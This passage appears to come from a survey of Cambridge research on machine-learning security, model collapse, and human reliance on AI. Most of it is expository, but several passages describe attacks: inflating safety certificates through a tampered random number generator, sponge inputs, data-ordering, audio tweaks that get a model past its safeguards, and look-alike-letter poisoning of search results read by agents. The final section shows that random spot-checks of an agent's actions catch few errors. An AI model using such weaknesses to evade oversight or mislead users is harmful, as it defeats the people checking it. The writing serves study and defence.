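A more general defence turns the text into a picture and reads it back with character-recognition software, so the model gets what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text.

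Nicholas Boucher extended the idea from machine learning to program code. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes code that looks harmless to a human reviewer but does something else when it runs. Before publishing, he and Anderson spent 99 days warning the companies and volunteers responsible for the affected software, and dozens of products received fixes.

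### Tampering with a safety certificate

A certificate can tell a hospital how far an input could change without changing the model's answer. *Randomised smoothing* is a popular way to produce one. The software adds random noise to an input thousands of times and counts how often the model gives each answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than

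$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the most common answer. Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The software only estimates the probabilities, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.32. If someone tampers with the noise so that $p_A$ appears to be 0.99 and $p_B$ 0.01, the radius becomes 0.58, although the model is no safer than before.

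In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) assumed that the attacker controlled only the random number generator. This is a strong assumption, but they cite a precedent in which the US National Security Agency put a backdoor in a standard generator to break encryption. They made small changes to the generator's output and certified 500 images.

Their best-known figure, an 81-fold overstatement of the radius, came from a single image. The same version of the attack more than doubled the radius for 18% of the images whose classification stayed the same, and reduced it for 24%. An inflated radius matters because earlier research had found that an attacker had a 53% chance of fooling a smoothed model within twice its true radius.

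Dahiya and colleagues also stress that such attacks are hard to detect with the tests that NIST, the American standards agency, recommends for random numbers, but the version that reached 81 failed several of these tests every time on sequences of a million bits. Two weaker versions were detectable only above about 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's minimum for the tests that caught them is 100. One of the two also passed a separate check of whether the noise followed a bell curve, but it overstated the radius by at most 6 times, and by 1.5 times or more for about 7% of images.

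They recommend testing the finished noise as well as the raw bits, and using much larger samples. The full set of NIST tests takes hours, so nobody can run it continuously while a model is working. Other safety methods also depend on random numbers. For example, someone who controlled the random passes in Gal's dropout method could presumably make a doubtful prediction look certain.

### Failures with no attacker

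The hospital's first scheduler put the stroke patient last even though nobody had tampered with it. Whether this is a security problem depends partly on the purpose of security. Availability means timely and reliable access, and a patient loses it whether a note written in good faith or a sponge attack overloaded the model. Shumailov and colleagues point out that worst-case inputs can occur by chance, and recommend searching for them in ordinary safety testing. Anderson's group also studied *model collapse*, the degradation of models trained on other models' output, which can happen without an attacker too.

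All four attacks have a correct result to compare with, such as an accurate translation or the true radius. The scheduler is a harder case because it did exactly what its reward specified, so protecting its integrity would have preserved the mistake.

A threat model could treat the scheduler itself as the attacker, with the goal of short waits, information about the whole queue and the ability to change its order. A sensible precaution would then be a separate rule that never lets a minor injury go ahead of a suspected stroke. But someone has to realise that stroke patients are at risk before writing that rule. The scheduler is therefore a security problem in that the system around it should limit the damage, but security methods alone would not have found the cause.

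Thinking in terms of an adversary can also distort priorities. A fault that occurs once in a million arrivals would appear about once in nine years in a department with 300 arrivals a day. Unless someone can trigger it at will, it matters far less than the ankle patients who jump the queue every day. Human attackers may give up if an attack becomes too expensive or risky, but those deterrents do not apply when training exploits a faulty reward. A search for signs of concealment could also miss a model that has learned to look for ambulances, because the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

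Alignment researchers could still learn a good deal from Anderson's group, because alignment experiments usually assume that no one has tampered with the shuffling or the random numbers. In CoinRun, for example, an attacker who controlled the sampling could keep the agent from ever seeing the few levels with a moved coin, so it would learn to ignore the coin. The dataset would still look varied to anyone who checked it. Security researchers could learn from alignment to ask whether a system would do the right thing if every component were sound. Disclosure works less well for this kind of failure than for a compiler bug, because developers may not know how to remove a goal from a trained network.

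### After Anderson

After Anderson's death in 2024, some of the work continued under Robert Mullins, a computer architecture researcher in the same department who had co-written *Sponge Examples*. Both he and Anderson are named as advisors on a 2025 Cambridge PhD thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security*, which moves from image classifiers to language models.

One of the Computer Laboratory's attacks gets a language model to ignore its safeguards by making inaudible changes to a sound recording. The Laboratory also found that larger language models learn harmful behaviour from a small amount of malicious training data more readily than smaller ones do. The larger Qwen models had been better at avoiding the habit of always choosing option A, so size doesn't help consistently.

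The thesis also includes defences. One is a filter that removes malicious text from the end of a prompt before the model reads it. Like the removal of invisible characters, this requires no change to the model. The thesis also identifies a weakness in *watermarks*, statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that are meant to show which text it wrote. In a long conversation, other participants start to copy the pattern, so a detector could attribute their words to the wrong model. The thesis also proposes that social media companies require more proof of identity from accounts with larger audiences, which continues Anderson's interest in policy.

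Among the older attacks, character attacks have become more relevant as language models have spread, because chatbots and agents read text from strangers. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed in *Boosting Big Brother* that unusual encodings could control which results Google and Bing returned for particular searches. Someone promoting a fake medicine could publish its name with look-alike letters on several websites and on social media. Anyone who copied the name into a search engine would then find mainly the promoter's own pages. Boucher's thesis extends the tests to chatbots that draw on search results. An agent that searches for its user could retrieve the same pages, and the user might never see the sources.

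Sponge attacks have become a research field. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) surveys versions for language models, object detectors and networks that adjust their computation to each input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends them to spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses to save energy. The same reasoning applies to agents that decide how long to work, since a misleading document could keep one running at its owner's expense. Anderson's advice to limit computation is easy to follow here, but a strict limit will also cut off some legitimate long tasks.

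Data-ordering attacks may be harder to carry out on large language models. The black-box attacker needs one full pass through the data to prepare, and developers often train a language model on most of its text only once. But an attacker who already had a copy of the data could prepare in advance, and later training on smaller datasets often involves several passes.

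## Model collapse: training on a model's own output

Training data can deteriorate without the tampering that the Computer Laboratory's attacks required, because people publish text written by language models and developers then collect it to train new models. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?* gives the example of a music model that is trained on Mozart but produces output more like Salieri, which is then used to train the next model.

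*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which the data that one generation of models produces pollute the training set of the next, so that the later models "mis-perceive reality". In *early model collapse*, the models begin to lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In *late model collapse*, they converge on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variety. The first version of the preprint, *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), called the process "model dementia", but the researchers dropped that name after readers objected that it trivialised the illness.

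### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a hospital trains a model to produce artificial patient records, so that it can share them without revealing anyone's history. One patient in 200 has a rare illness. If the model reproduces that rate perfectly and generates 100 records, there is a 61% chance that none of them has the illness ($0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$). If none does, a second model trained only on those records would give the illness a probability of zero. If each later model is also trained only on the previous model's records, the illness can't return, and eventually every record will show the same condition.

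This is *statistical approximation error*, which comes from having a finite number of samples. Shumailov and colleagues consider it the main cause of collapse, and they name two others. *Functional expressivity error* occurs when a model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heart rates of babies and adults would produce many patients with heart rates between those of the two groups, however much data it had. *Functional approximation error* comes from the learning procedure, such as a biased training algorithm or a poorly chosen objective. These errors can compound over generations, though they sometimes partly cancel.

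The less often something occurred in the original text, the sooner it tends to disappear. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) derived a formula for this in models that only copy word frequencies. By their formula, a word that occurred five times in the original text has about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten generations, however long the text was. A word that occurred 100 times would almost certainly survive.

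### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

The main theorem in the *Nature* paper is about bell curves, or Gaussian distributions. Each generation draws a fixed number of samples from the last bell curve, estimates their mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\Sigma_n$, and uses these for the next curve. As the number of generations $n$ grows,

$$E\big[W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_n,\Sigma_n),\,\mathcal{D}_0\big)\big] \to \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_n \to 0 \text{ with probability } 1$$

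where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the original distribution and $W_2$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The curve therefore narrows to a point, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit.

The narrowing is easiest to see with *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. It measures the spread around the samples' own mean, which is always at least as close to them as the true mean is, so on average it slightly underestimates the variance. With $n$ samples, the expected estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026) recover as a special case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. If each generation is refitted to 100 samples from the last, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, and after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about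 37%, of the original.

The theorem assumes a corrected estimate without this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any one run still tends to zero. Suppose the variance rises or falls by 50% with equal probability at each step. The average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave the variance at $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance shrinks in most runs. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the corrected estimate, and about 13% with maximum likelihood.

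Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the distance in the theorem grows because each generation gets the mean slightly wrong, and these errors add up like the steps of a random walk. Losing the tails does not cause this growth, so the theorem's two results describe separate failures.

Late collapse is slow in models this simple. Suresh and colleagues found that it takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, so with a million samples it would take about a million generations. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate from a similar calculation that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Early collapse can still happen quickly, since a word that occurred five times can vanish within ten generations even from an enormous text.

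### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each stretch of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

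The researchers measured quality by *perplexity* on real WikiText-2 text kept out of training. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after learning from the real articles. By the ninth generation, perplexity had risen to 53, according to *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. It rose only to 37 when each generation's training data included a random tenth of the original data.

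Keeping a tenth of the original data therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage. However, those models were also trained for ten passes through their data instead of five, which may have affected the result.

Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers penalised repeated phrases to check whether such repetition explained the decline, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

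This was still far from total collapse. A perplexity of 53 is much better than 115, and the 2023 preprint reported only early signs of collapse in language models fine-tuned this way. The researchers chose not to train language models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions. The preprint reported more complete collapse in smaller models. After 20 generations, an image model trained on handwritten digits produced what looked like a blend of all the digits.

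### Adding data instead of replacing them

In most of these tests, each generation's output replaced the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with adding the new output to all the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with each generation when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they added to it.

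A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each model estimates only an average, and each batch of generated data has a random error with an expected square of $s^2$. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full, and the expected squared error after $n$ generations is $n s^2$. If the batches accumulate, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data. Its error moves the estimate by only $1/i$ as much, so the total is

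$$s^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\Big) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,s^2 \approx 1.64\,s^2$$

After 100 generations, the squared error is $100\,s^2$ with replacement and less than $1.64\,s^2$ with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation bounds the error in this way when each model fits a straight-line relationship. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result to a broad family of statistical models.

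The larger dataset explains only part of why accumulation helps. If each generation instead trains on a larger and larger set made entirely by the previous model, the terms in the sum are $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on. The total is about 5.2 after 100 generations and grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in their language models, which still got worse under this arrangement, but more slowly.

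Accumulation also limits the loss of variance in a bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer proved that if the process starts with 100 real samples and keeps all its data, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if everything added later is synthetic. In the worked example, where each generation replaced the last, it fell to 37%.

### Why both results can be right

The two groups' experiments agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduced collapse when they replaced the data, and Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping some original data reduced the damage. In the *Nature* paper's general set-up, each training set can mix three sources: a share $\alpha_i$ from the newest model, a share $\beta_i$ from the previous generation's data and a share $\gamma_i$ from the original data. The theorem sets $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ to zero, so each model learns only from the one before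 it. (The printed article mistakenly had $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ as zero; Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Author Correction*.) The 2023 preprint also included a simulation in which all the data accumulated, and the estimates became steadier over time.

The accumulation assumption fits practice better. Existing internet data remains available after a model is trained, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. But developers cannot always train on all their data. If they train on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool, the error seems to level off, although nobody had proved this by early 2025.

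Some of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image model doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the model had become worse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't, because the error had stopped rising. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict standard, comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero. A developer who has already used all the available real data can't add more, so the more useful question is whether adding synthetic data is better than adding nothing.

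In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own tests on pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses. This loss of detail is early collapse, which a bound on average error doesn't rule out. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation works under standard statistical assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero. But they also constructed families of models in which the first model is excellent and the second can fail badly, even with the original data still in the training set. These families are artificial, and they think that neural networks mostly satisfy the standard assumptions, at least approximately.

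### Filtered synthetic data

Developers now deliberately generate synthetic training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this data as a response to the growing demand for training data. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents a framework for producing it, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models entirely on it. Models have continued to improve, so the prediction that synthetic data would soon make new models useless looks wrong.

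This is consistent with the *Nature* paper, which warned about "indiscriminate" use of generated text. A developer who checks a model's answers to maths problems and keeps only the correct ones adds information that the model did not supply. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies in which even minimal feedback of this kind substantially reduced the risk of collapse.

However, filtering is better at removing wrong text than at restoring missing text. If the hospital discarded artificial records that looked odd, it would probably discard records of rare illnesses first. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that biased selection can speed up collapse. Shumailov and colleagues were concerned about rare cases partly because these often matter to marginalised groups. Schaeffer and colleagues reject most of the alarm about collapse, but they also expect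 models to lose some rare cases.

Text collected from the web is harder to filter because it often has no reliable label showing who or what wrote it. Turgeman and Tirer studied this case for bell curves, with real and generated data mixed together and treated alike. They proved that the estimates eventually converge on the truth if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small that share is. But convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error in the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, it takes about 32 times as much. Fresh human data and ways to identify it therefore remain valuable even where collapse can be avoided.

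### Who did the work

The *Nature* paper had six authors. According to the paper, Ilia Shumailov, then at Oxford, and Zakhar Shumaylov, at Cambridge, proposed the idea, led the research and the mathematics, and ran the experiments on the smaller models. The two contributed equally. Ilia Shumailov and Yiren Zhao, at Imperial College London, ran the language model experiments. Nicolas Papernot at Toronto, Yarin Gal at Oxford and Ross Anderson, who had posts at Cambridge and Edinburgh, supervised the work.

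Oxford has the strongest institutional claim to the research. Shumailov did the work as a junior research fellow at an Oxford college, according to Christ Church's *Could machine learning models cause their own collapse?*, and the University of Oxford's *New research warns of potential ‘collapse’ of machine learning models* describes it as a study from Gal's group. Cambridge's main contribution was Shumaylov's share of the theory and the smaller experiments, which came from the applied mathematics department rather than Engineering or the Computer Laboratory. The Computer Laboratory's direct contribution was Anderson's supervision. Shumailov had also worked with Anderson there earlier, and Gal had done a PhD in the Engineering department. Anderson died before the article appeared, and his co-authors dedicated it to his memory.

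## Trust, explanation and reliance

A hospital triage model trained on sound data and protected from attackers could still lead to worse decisions, because nurses might follow it when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Adrian Weller has worked on this problem in the Engineering department since at least 2017. Umang Bhatt and Katherine Collins, who both did doctoral research in CBL, regularly write papers with him. The group's early papers were about explaining models, and most later ones are about what people do with a model's advice.

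### Trusting a system and relying on it

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from a definition in sociology. A person *trusts* a system if they believe it will act in their interest and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust concerns a particular expectation, which the paper calls a *contract*, such as "this score is right for adults". A system is *trustworthy* for a contract if it can keep that contract, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is *warranted* if it results from that ability. *Distrust* is a belief that the system might not act in one's interest, so a nurse who has never heard of a system neither trusts nor distrusts it.

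*Reliance* is a behaviour, and a person can rely on a system without trusting it. An exhausted nurse with thirty people waiting, for example, may accept a system's score without believing it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines *overreliance* as relying on a system beyond what its abilities warrant, either by accepting a wrong output or by handing over a decision that a person should have kept. *Underreliance* is relying on a system less than its abilities warrant.

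Suppose the triage model misjudges 5 adults in 100 and a nurse working alone misjudges 15. In the first week, a day nurse sees the model give a low score to a man who is having a heart attack, and never looks at its scores again. This distrust of a good system leads to ten more mistakes per hundred adults. A night nurse has watched the model do well with adults for months and accepts its score for a baby. This trust is unwarranted, because the same model misjudges 30 children in 100 and a nurse working alone misjudges only 10.

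Psychologists have documented both mistakes. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms people. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a review for forensic scientists, describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm err became less likely to choose it, even when the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. The night nurse's mistake is closer to *automation complacency*, which gets worse with fatigue and multitasking, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*. Both are common in emergency departments.

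### Who uses explanations

An *explanation* is any account that helps a person understand why a model behaved as it did. It can be *local*, covering one prediction, or *global*, covering the whole model. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight purposes of transparency, from helping a developer fix a fault to letting a regulator trace the causes of a crash. Six broadly benefit society if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it is accurate and hides nothing important. The other two benefit the company running the system, by making users comfortable enough to keep using it or by steering them towards a purchase.

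Weller worried that an explanation can persuade people without telling them anything. In a 1978 experiment, researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason and 94% when they said they were in a rush. "Because I have to make copies" explains nothing, but it worked 93% of the time. Letting someone make a few copies is a small favour, so a nurse deciding about a patient would have more reason to notice an empty explanation, but might still miss it when tired at the end of a night shift.

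*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examines who receives explanations in practice. The paper, presented at a conference in January 2020, draws on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation software, led hour-long interviews with about twenty data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. The researchers also interviewed about thirty people from around twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. These interviews lasted thirty minutes to two hours and covered which explanations each organisation used, for whom and why.

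Machine learning engineers were the main users of explanations, and mostly used them to find faults in their own models. Of the eight deployed systems in the paper's table, five gave explanations to engineers, and the other three gave them to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None gave them to loan applicants or patients. In the one healthcare example, about access to the American public insurance scheme Medicare, the explanations went to engineers.

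Organisations kept explanations in-house for several reasons. Some took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could leak private training data. Others revealed that the model relied on a correlation with no causal basis, which is useful to engineers but awkward to show customers. Many organisations were also unclear about what they wanted explanations for. One interviewee described senior managers promoting explainability, which sometimes became a formality.

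The interviews also showed that organisations generally expected a good explanation to match the judgement of experts in the field. Weller had already argued against this for images. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a good explanation highlights the snow, even though a zoologist would not. Preferring explanations that experts agree with defeats the purpose of explaining, because an organisation will then tend to discard the ones that reveal a fault.

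The sample was small and far from random, but members of a body devoted to responsible AI were probably more likely than other companies to explain decisions to the public, which makes the result more striking. Academic research had a similar bias towards insiders. CLUE, the method for explaining uncertainty that Bhatt helped to develop, was tested only on machine learning students. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain itself, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can still give unfaithful and inconsistent explanations.

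### When to show the model's advice

In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) present the ideal as *algorithmic vigilance*, halfway between refusing to use a system and leaving everything to it. They suggest that telling people how confident and accurate a system is, or changing who does which task, may promote vigilance much better than explanations do.

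The two nurses' error rates show how much the division of tasks can matter. A simple hypothetical case has 100 adults and 100 children, and the only decision is whether each patient is urgent.

| Who decides | Errors, adults | Errors, children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Nurse alone | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Nurse sees every score and tosses a coin when they disagree | 10 | 20 | 30 |
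| Model for adults, nurse for children | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Selective deferral removes 10 of the nurse's 25 errors, although neither the nurse nor the model has improved. A nurse who sees every score but cannot tell which ones to trust makes more errors than a nurse with no model. If the mistakes within each age group are independent, nurse and model are both wrong about only 4 of the 200 patients, so a finer rule could remove more errors. But if the model also misjudged 20 adults, the nurse would do best to ignore it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* likewise concludes from experiments with decision aids that people and aids should work together only when their abilities complement each other.

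A hospital would rarely have such a table for each nurse. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that learns one person's strengths while that person works. Let $r_A(x;h)$ be the probability that person $h$ gets case $x$ wrong when shown support $A$, which could be a model's prediction, other people's opinions or nothing. The best policy shows whichever support gives the lowest chance of error:

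$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_A\; r_A(x;h)$$

Modiste initially sets every $r_A$ to 0.5. After each decision, it records the case, the support and whether the person was right. For a new case, one version of the tool finds the most similar past cases and averages the person's errors under each kind of support. It then chooses the support with the lowest average, after an adjustment that favours kinds of support with little data. Researchers call this a *contextual bandit* problem because the program has information about each case (the context) but receives only the result of the option it chose, like a gambler choosing between slot machines.

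They first tested Modiste on simulated people, whose abilities they based on measurements of 20 volunteers. For simulated people who needed different support for different pictures, always showing other people's opinions led to 27 more errors per 100 decisions than the best possible policy. A single policy chosen by majority vote led to 15 more, and the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste to 8 more. Personalising the support could not help simulated people who did equally well with any kind.

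The trial with real users had 80 participants. Thirty identified animals in 100 pictures, which the researchers had blurred or otherwise spoiled so that each kind of support helped with only some animals. Over the last ten pictures, people using the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than each of the five comparison groups ($p < 0.001$), though each group had only five people. The other fifty participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and mathematics, with or without answers from an early OpenAI model. People using Modiste did better than unaided people ($p < 0.01$) but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answers.

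Selective advice therefore clearly helped only where the researchers had made the strengths complementary. The quiz is closer to ordinary use, and most participants there were better off with the model. Modiste did learn to hide the model's answers on mathematics, its weak subject, from some people who were good at it. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so Modiste would help even less on a quiz like this.

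Using Modiste in a hospital would raise two further difficulties. Participants in the study found out immediately whether they had been right, but a nurse may not learn for days what was wrong with a patient, and may never hear about those who went home. Modiste also learns by trying out kinds of support that may turn out to be unhelpful, which is harmless in a task with pictures but could harm patients.

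Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, propose a more ambitious "thought partner", which would reason about what its user knows and wants as well as about the world. Modiste's record of errors is a much simpler model of a person. A richer model would help a system explain things at the right level, but it would also help a system with the wrong goal influence its user. For instance, it would have helped the simulated recommender in Krueger's example make its users more predictable.

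### Measuring overreliance

Most experiments on reliance follow a *judge-advisor* design, in which a person gives an answer, sees advice and then gives a final answer. The crudest measure is how often the final answer agrees with the advice, but this also counts people who would have agreed anyway. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the advice. For numerical answers, the *weight of advice* is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. If a nurse first estimates a 40% chance of intensive care, sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, the weight is $(55-40)/(60-40) = 0.75$.

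None of these measures shows whether people were right to change their answer, so researchers compare how often people follow the model's advice when it is good and when it is bad. If nurses switch to the model's answer in 80% of cases where it is right and 70% where it is wrong, they are following it almost indiscriminately.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these measures fail for language models. A doctor might discuss a case with a chatbot for twenty minutes, accept its list of possible illnesses, reject its first choice and adopt its way of describing the problem, with no single moment of acceptance. Some questions, such as those about careers, also have no agreed right answer. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text users keep in their own, whether users open the sources, and how reliance changes over a conversation.

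They also propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that a person overrelies if they use the model and don't get the result they wanted. This definition is easier to apply to open-ended tasks, but it doesn't separate bad judgement from bad luck. A doctor would count as overreliant for following excellent advice if the patient died, but not for following reckless advice if the patient survived.

It is not clear how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and counted a report only when all three agreed that it involved overreliance. The yearly number has risen as more organisations have adopted AI, and overreliance has remained a substantial share of the incidents. But the database contains only failures that someone reported, so it cannot be used to measure how often people rely on AI wrongly. The researchers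 acknowledge that evidence is scarce and blame this partly on the lack of good measures, which is a good reason to develop better ones.

Their argument about skills is stronger. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, which matters little because calculators are almost always right and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Language models make more mistakes, and the skills at risk include the judgement people need to catch them.

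### Trials of people with and without AI

A *human uplift study* measures how much access to AI changes what people can do, usually by giving it to a random half of the participants. AI companies and governments use such studies to judge, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues, including Bhatt (2026), interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. They discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants. Three of the studies were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons.

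Paskov and colleagues identify nine difficulties, most of them familiar from trials in other fields. The one they consider specific to language models is that the treatment can change during the trial. Pills in a drug trial stay the same, but one interviewee described a model that began refusing requests after an update, with no way to get the earlier version back.

It is also difficult to stop control groups from using AI. Participants can open a chatbot on their phones, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI raises the success rate at a task from 20% to 40%. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, that group's success rate becomes 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. In a study of dangerous abilities, this error makes the model look safer. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit to cheating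 afterwards without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

Results also go out of date. A trial measures what people can do with today's model and their current skills, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs to know what people will be able to do with it after years of practice. A trial also tests only a few routes to a harmful result, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

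*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than test for significance, since regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed descriptions would help explain why a trial found no effect. But AI companies have promised safeguards once a model crosses certain risk thresholds, and deciding whether it has crossed one requires a yes-or-no answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes the opposite approach, offering 33 guidelines for making such trials more uniform.

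### Evaluating AI without comparing it to a person

In August 2026, *Science* published "The next Turing tests", a policy article by José Hernández-Orallo, Collins, Bhatt, Stephen Cave and three others. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Researchers abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but the article argues that the ideal of human likeness still shapes talk of general intelligence and superintelligence, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

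The article proposes three standpoints instead. *Diversity* is about whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a role. *Partnership* is about whether working with the system makes people more capable over time or wears down their skills. *Systemicity* is about whether using it is good for society.

For the triage model, the table of errors by age group begins to measure diversity. A trial that also tested nurses without the model a year later would give some evidence about partnership. Systemicity is much harder to measure, because a tool can help each user and still make everyone worse off when they all use it. Weller's 2017 paper gave an example from traffic theory. Six cars each take 83 minutes to cross a network of roads. When all the drivers learn of a hidden link road and choose their fastest route, the extra congestion raises every journey to 92 minutes. Similarly, if every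 hospital in a city used the same software to send patients to the emptiest emergency department, they might all choose the same one, and a study of a single hospital would not predict this.

### An agent with little supervision

All of this work can improve how people use a system without showing that the system is aligned. For example, as long as every urgent patient arrives by ambulance, the ambulance-first scheduler makes excellent decisions, nurses who follow it get better results, and a randomized trial would show a benefit. The nurses' reliance would look appropriate on every measure above until a stroke patient arrived in a relative's car and the scheduler failed to prioritize them.

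The reply is that most harm from AI so far has depended on how people used it, and much of that harm can happen even when the model doesn't have a wrong goal. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. A better-aligned model could still have made the mistake, and the lawyers would have caught it if they had checked. An aligned triage model could also misjudge babies because its training data included none, and the nurse would still need to know when to overrule it.

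Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent control its beds overnight. The agent reads notes, books scans and moves patients, taking 500 actions before morning, when a manager reviews ten at random. If one action was seriously wrong, the manager has a 2% chance of seeing it, and by then the agent has already carried it out. Modiste doesn't apply here because nobody is waiting for advice, and neither does the switch fraction, because the manager never gives an answer.

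The reply is weaker in this setting but still partly holds. A person still decided to give the agent control, and Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of overreliance includes delegating a decision that one should have kept. The hospital can limit which actions the agent takes alone and require approval before it moves anyone from intensive care. But the manager is likely to become less careful as the agent gets better. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research showing that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a more capable system's errors are harder to spot because its output is more convincing.

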